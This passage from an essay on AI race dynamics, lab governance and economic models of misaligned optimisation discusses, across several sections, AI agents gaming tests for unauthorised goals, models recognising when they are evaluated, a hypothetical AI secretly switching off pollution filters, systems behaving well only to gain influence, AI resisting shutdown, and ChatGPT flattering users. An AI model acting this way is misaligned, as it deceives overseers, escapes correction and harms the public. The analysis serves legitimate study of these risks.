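Racing alone may also be less attractive than the table assumes, since an accident would hurt the company that caused it. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 8, each company would do best to copy the other. A would slow if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to slow, so the companies would mainly need a way to trust each other. That gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If slowing pays only when everybody does it, and each of four rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to slow, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds needed.

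Anthropic's revised policy fits this second game better, because the company promises to match careful rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged governments to develop ways to slow AI if safety fell behind. Companies in either game could sincerely support that letter and keep racing in the meantime.

In his September essay, Amodei addressed the problem of trust by proposing that each company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others watch is different from slowing down. The November delay partly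 answers this objection, since Anthropic announced it without waiting for a rival to do the same.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it doesn't impose the charge required in the first game. It could help in the second game if the auditors let each company see what the others are doing.

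Competition law hinders a firmer agreement to slow down. A slowdown is easier to sustain when companies can see what their rivals are doing and respond quickly, and the same conditions let sellers keep prices high. A pact to release fewer models could also protect profits at customers' expense. Amodei has therefore asked the American government for a legal waiver. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on how to reduce the risk of breaking the law.

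### Boards, lawsuits and evaluators

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This gives them a stronger legal basis than most directors have for turning down profit. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* says that Anthropic's governance structure may also make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors. That should help protect it from the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model, in which a bidder who cares only about money buys a company that gives up some profit for ethical reasons.

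The same protection does nothing if the directors themselves give in to commercial pressure. Anthropic's board can change the safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The trust has gained some power over outside reviews, but the policy does not let it veto changes.

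OpenAI relies on a non-profit to control its business. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board's formal power is therefore weaker when employees can work elsewhere and investors can move their money.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm only up to what it can afford. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than $2 trillion, so it expects to lose at most $20 billion. A $50 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth twice its price to society, but the company would lose money by buying it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei wants to keep existing liability but doubts that it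 is enough without regulation.

Warning investors about a risk doesn't make the public safer. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that approved disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. This protects the company against claims by its shareholders.

Reputation may have more influence on AI companies. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take an interest in the same practice. He calls this a race to the top. His account is plausible because skilled staff are scarce, but it is the only evidence given. thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads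 its rivals to do the same, and that it could still set an example if it were in second place.

Evaluators could check such claims. Anthropic says evaluators may publish their findings, and that it may remove sensitive details but not a finding it merely dislikes. Similar evaluators in Wells Fargo's branches could have helped its directors, who received far too low a figure for dismissals. However, thezvi reports that both AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can also publicise problems they find but cannot stop the training.

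Anthropic warned investors that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An outside evaluator running the same tests would face the same limitation.

### Rival states and belief in AI

Rivalry between countries is another reason to race, besides money. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

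A company can also conveniently use fear of a rival state to justify doing what is already profitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead that regulation would let the largest companies write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

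Many people in the industry also believe that AI will do enormous good. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry even at a non-profit or a government laboratory. They could also see the money from Anthropic's sale of shares in November as a means to the cures, though the belief does not explain why the company sold them.

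These motives matter when choosing a remedy. A fine can outweigh the profit from racing, but it may not deter people who think that a delay would cause deaths or let a rival state take the lead. They might be more willing to stop if the law restricted their competitors too. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the authorities block a model's training as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), though an American law could not stop a laboratory in China.

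## Whether AI enlarges the harm: arguments and models

Judging whether AI will enlarge the harm from narrow targets across a whole society requires models and arguments from history, because nobody can observe the same economy both with and without AI. The German petrol stations and Facebook's chronological feeds allowed something like that comparison, but each for a single product. The answers from models and history depend heavily on the assumptions.

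### A measure that helps before it harms

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the theorem about unmeasured goods that Neth built on. In the paper, a person gives a machine a goal that omits some of what she cares about, and the machine takes resources from the omitted things to raise its score.

In a simple case, a company's software divides 100 units of effort between sales, which the company measures, and care for customers, which it doesn't. Welfare is the square root of the sales units plus the square root of the care units, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

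| Sales | Care | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Welfare rises until sales reach 50, so a manager who checked the results early would conclude that the target worked. At 80 welfare is back where it started, and at 100 it is a quarter lower. The rows differ only in how hard the target is optimised. A target that does some good when people pursue it half-heartedly can therefore do harm once software is used to optimise it thoroughly.

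Welfare can't fall below 10 here, because spending on care can't fall below zero. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result, welfare eventually falls below any given level, whatever method the machine uses. This requires that at least one omitted good can get very bad, and that giving up more and more of one good for another eventually stops being worthwhile. If the omitted goods can't fall far, maximising the measure may do no harm.

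Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to an invented content feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community, and welfare is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. Software that maximised only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each, and welfare would be 14.1 if the other two fell to zero. In their simulation, whichever pair the software maximises, welfare eventually falls below its starting level.

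### Changing less, or changing the goal

One remedy is to forbid the software to affect anything its goal leaves out. With care fixed at 80, sales have to stay at 20, so the rule prevents welfare from falling to 10 but also from rising to 14.1. The rule works better when some resources are idle. A company that starts with 20 units on sales, 70 on care and 10 unused could put the spare 10 into sales, which would raise welfare from 12.8 to 13.8. In practice, the rule is difficult to apply because the software has to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

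The other remedy is to keep revising the goal. The person rewards whatever currently adds most to welfare for the resources it uses, lets the software make a small change, and then reassesses. At 20 units of sales, one more unit of sales adds twice as much welfare as one more unit of care, so she rewards sales. At 50 the two are worth the same and she stops. This works only if the software lets her change its goal and doesn't waste the resources it takes from care. If it might destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in sales, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

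Finally, the shift must be slow enough for the manager to correct. Suppose she needs two quarters to notice that sales have passed 50 and to change the goal. Staff who shift 5 units a quarter will have reached 60 by then, and welfare will still be about 14.1. Software that shifts 30 a quarter will have reached 100, and welfare will be 10. The target, the manager and her delay are the same in both cases, so the extra harm comes entirely from speed.

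Both remedies assume that whoever sets the goal cares about what it leaves out, which the owner of the polluting plant may not.

### Getting what people can measure

In his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to society as a whole. He doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with a malicious machine taking everyone by surprise. In the first of his two stories, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure", and goals that are hard to measure fall behind. For example, police could train software to reduce reported crime, because reports provide plenty of training data. But discouraging victims from coming forward would also reduce reported crime.

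People would notice the early failures, improve the measures and ban particular abuses, which Christiano expects to work for a while. As the systems became more complicated, people would also need software to find the faults, and that software would pursue some measurable goal of its own. Eventually, reformers would face the combined opposition of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an online reply, raises three objections without claiming that any is decisive. The first is that organisations have long been getting better at pursuing measurable goals, through accounting, statistics and computers, and most people are far better off than their ancestors. This is a good reason to doubt that a growing gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals must end in disaster. It is weaker evidence about how much damage happens before the correction, which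 took half a century in the case of leaded petrol.

Christiano's argument also depends on machine learning favouring measurable goals more strongly than human organisations do. This premise is weaker than it was in 2019, when most systems learned to raise a numerical score, but it still has some support. Language models can follow an instruction such as "be tactful" without a numerical measure of tact, so they may help with vague goals too. But developers still train them partly on ratings. ChatGPT began flattering users after OpenAI gave more weight to their approval, which is much easier to collect than evidence that its advice helped them.

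### An economy that needs people less

In Christiano's first story, people fail to say what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose out even if each AI system did as its owner asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because she earns wages too. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

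If AI does the work more cheaply, the second reason disappears. The first gets weaker too, since people without wages have little to spend and can't strike effectively. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. The owners of AI use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to get enough resources to survive. Yudkowsky's point about staff who might refuse concerns single companies, and this argument extends it to whole societies.

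The starting point is sound, but the need for workers has never protected everybody. Refiners put lead into the air that children breathed, even though they needed workers and customers. Conversely, most retired people in rich countries do no paid work, yet they receive pensions and medical care, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that younger people's work pays for these benefits.

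Whether lost wages mean lost income depends on who owns the machines and what the government taxes. In an economy that produces 100, workers might receive 60 and owners 40. If AI tripled output but cut the workers' share to 10 per cent, workers would receive 30 and owners 270. A 20 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise 54, and giving it all to workers would bring them to 84, more than they started with. Automation alone therefore doesn't have to make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but they still expect people to lose influence over the economy.

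The argument therefore depends on politics, particularly on whether governments would still tax the owners of AI once they no longer needed everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes and soldiers. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) mention the opposite case, states that live on oil revenue and have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth. Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, did not neglect its citizens. Good institutions may therefore survive a windfall, but Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its citizens to work.

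The final step, from lost influence to destitution, has the least support. As long as AI systems belong to people, their earnings go to people, although perhaps to very few. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI systems controlled resources themselves, either because the law allowed it or because their owners had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some systems might effectively own themselves, but the worst outcome they describe would require this, or something like it, to become normal.

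Small differences in confidence compound over an argument this long. It has four steps: lost wages, lost political influence, failure to reverse the trend, and destitution. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent for each step, the figure is about 6 per cent. But the sequence could stop after the second step and still leave most people much worse off. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

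### Prices that restrain AI agents

Markets can also push in the other direction. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem that the test was for. The owner can't control the division. The agent chooses it to maximise

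m × profit from useful work + score from the unauthorised task,

where m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that affects everybody.

When agents across the economy divert more capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall. Both changes make an extra unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

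The restraint weakens if diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely. Pinter gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of unauthorised behaviour that harms people outside the firm. In the model, a disaster destroys part of everyone's business income but does not change the agent's test score. The table shows the results of Pinter's formulas for parameter values from the paper's examples.

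| | Expected profit from a little more useful work, per unit |
|---|---|
| No capacity diverted | 0.20 |
| Half diverted, no risk of disaster | 0.35 |
| Half diverted, 22% risk of losing a fifth of output | 0.33 |
| Half diverted, 92% risk of losing almost everything | 0.03 |

A moderate risk barely affects the discipline. Under the severe risk, agents gain little from useful work, and each diverts capacity because the others do. The same economy can then settle into either a good state or a bad one. In Pinter's main illustration, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity in the good state and 87 per cent in the bad one.

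To get a rough idea of which is more realistic, Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values, three times each. Their central answers imply only the good state, with between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity diverted and a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of disaster. This is very weak evidence because, as Pinter acknowledges, the low results mostly repeat the models' guesses about how much agents would divert without a shared risk. The models also produced 36 scenarios, two of which had disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

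A more basic limitation of the model is that prices restrain the agent only because it values profit. Pinter suggests that it might value profit because revenue pays for its computing. An agent that valued only its test score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

Another of Pinter's examples supports part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In it, AI takes over more tasks, reducing the share that still needs people from 65 to 55 per cent. The AI serves its owners better, because output rises by 5 per cent and agents divert 6.6 per cent of capacity instead of 11.4. But wages fall by 11 per cent, which leaves people who live on their wages worse off.

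### Slow adoption and better measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They think organisations will adopt AI only as fast as they can reorganise, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give laws and institutions time to adapt.

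If they are right, AI will change most companies at a rate closer to the staff's 5 units a quarter than to the software's 30. But the extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and the lead industry spent decades funding the research that regulators relied on. Some uses of AI also need very little reorganisation. A landlord can accept recommended rents, and a company can replace its advertising copy in an afternoon. Adoption is likely to be fastest for these uses, where the harm falls on customers rather than on the company.

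AI could also improve the targets themselves. Wells Fargo counted accounts and Facebook counted comments partly because both were easy to count. A language model can read thousands of complaints or nursing notes, which no manager has time to do. In the sales example, the company might pay for care as well as sales, but at only half of care's true value. Software that maximised this score would stop at 80 units of sales and 20 of care. Welfare would be 13.4 instead of 10, so paying for care at even half its value prevents the whole loss.

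Edelman and colleagues propose to build a market on such measures. An AI intermediary would negotiate for thousands of customers at once and pay suppliers according to how much they helped those customers, judged by the customers' own values. A gym would earn money for keeping its members healthy instead of profiting from those who forgot to cancel. The intermediary would also give scattered customers more bargaining power against a large supplier.

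Edelman and colleagues cite a process in which a language model finds out what people value by interviewing them about difficult choices. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. Some of the process's designers also helped to write *Full-Stack Alignment*. It is also much easier for people to agree that a survey is fair than to agree on how much a company should be paid.

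Suppliers would have a strong reason to game the new measure, as Wells Fargo's staff did with customer surveys. If a supplier were paid according to its users' well-being, its AI assistant could coach them to report feeling well. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the problems they haven't solved.

Regulators could also gain from cheaper measurement. The neighbours of the polluting plant lost 30 million in the two years the regulator took to notice it. Software that spotted the smoke within a month would cut their loss to 1.25 million, if the regulator then acted at once. But the plant's owner can buy similar software to find out what the inspectors miss, and usually has more money to spend on one plant than the inspectors do.

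### An obedient AI and a disobedient one

A perfect measure of what an owner wants wouldn't protect outsiders if the owner wants something that harms them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of trading software that follows the letter of financial rules while exploiting gaps in them. Pricing software that raises rents for landlords does what they bought it to do. AI alignment, in the narrow sense of making a system do what its owner wants, closes the gap between target and purpose but not the gap between profit and public welfare.

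Making the owner pay for the damage has the opposite limitation. Suppose an AI system runs the polluting plant, where a filter costing 4 million would prevent 15 million of damage. A disobedient version of the system learned in training to avoid stoppages and secretly switches off any filter because filters sometimes jam. The table shows the combined result for the firm and its neighbours, in millions.

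| | Firm pays nothing for damage | Firm pays for damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys the owner | −5 (no filter) | 6 (filter works) |
| AI switches filters off | −5 (no filter) | −9 (filter bought but off) |

The owner buys a filter only if there is a charge, and the filter helps only if the AI leaves it on, so neither the charge nor an obedient AI works alone. The charge alone produces the worst result, because the firm pays for a filter that the AI turns off.

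The charge does make obedience valuable to the owner. An obedient system would turn her loss of 9 million a year into a profit of 6 million, so she would pay up to 15 million a year for one. That is a strong reason to fund alignment research, but the research may still fail. The charge also doesn't influence the AI directly unless its developer has already made it care about the owner's money.

Christiano's second story is about systems that are harder to control. Training favours whatever gains influence, much as competition does among companies, so it could produce systems that behave well only while that helps them gain more influence. Fining their owners might encourage better tests, but such a system would have a strong incentive to pass them.

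### Taxes, limits and public ownership

Taxes on AI are harder to design than the charge on the plant. In the simplest version of Pinter's model, firms install too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk that its agents create for everybody else, so a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With two industries, a tax on AI can do harm if it falls on the wrong one. In Pinter's example, more AI in the consumer-device industry makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the agents in software firms do more useful work and total diversion falls.

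Pinter's results favour moving a little of firms' spending from AI capacity to hidden tests and other checks, which reduce an agent's reward from the unauthorised task. Starting from what firms would choose for themselves, this shift makes people better off because the shared risk falls and useful production hardly changes. If every firm simply buys more checks instead, wages rise as production grows, which cancels part of the benefit. A regulator would still need to confirm that the checks worked.

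In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to growth is unlikely to serve human well-being or the environment. They would replace growth as the economy's goal with meeting everyone's needs within the planet's limits, restrict the energy or computing power AI can use, and tax its environmental damage. They also prefer AI tools that people control to agents that act on their own.

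To avoid excessive optimisation pressure, O'Neill and colleagues want AI to satisfice, which means reaching an adequate level of several important things without pushing any of them to the extreme. In the sales example, software told to stop at 50 units of sales would produce the best result, even though nobody measured care. Software told to stop at 90 would leave welfare at 12.6, below where it began. The limit therefore works only if somebody knows roughly where the damage starts. Adding a minimum for care, as they would presumably want, would be safer, but somebody would have to measure care.

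O'Neill and colleagues' claim that a growth-oriented economy trains AI to pursue growth is too loose. Developers train models on text, ratings and tasks, not GDP. O'Neill and colleagues also find a paperclip maximiser harder to imagine if people ask AI to meet human needs within planetary limits. But Bostrom's argument about intermediate steps applies here too, because a system pursuing that goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

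They would also turn the main AI laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership, or put development under national or international control, perhaps in an institution like the physics laboratory CERN. A single international laboratory would end the race between the companies that joined it, but it would not remove the danger of narrow targets, which also caused harm in Soviet factories and the Phoenix hospital system. Its staff would still need a way to train a model that leaves the filter on.
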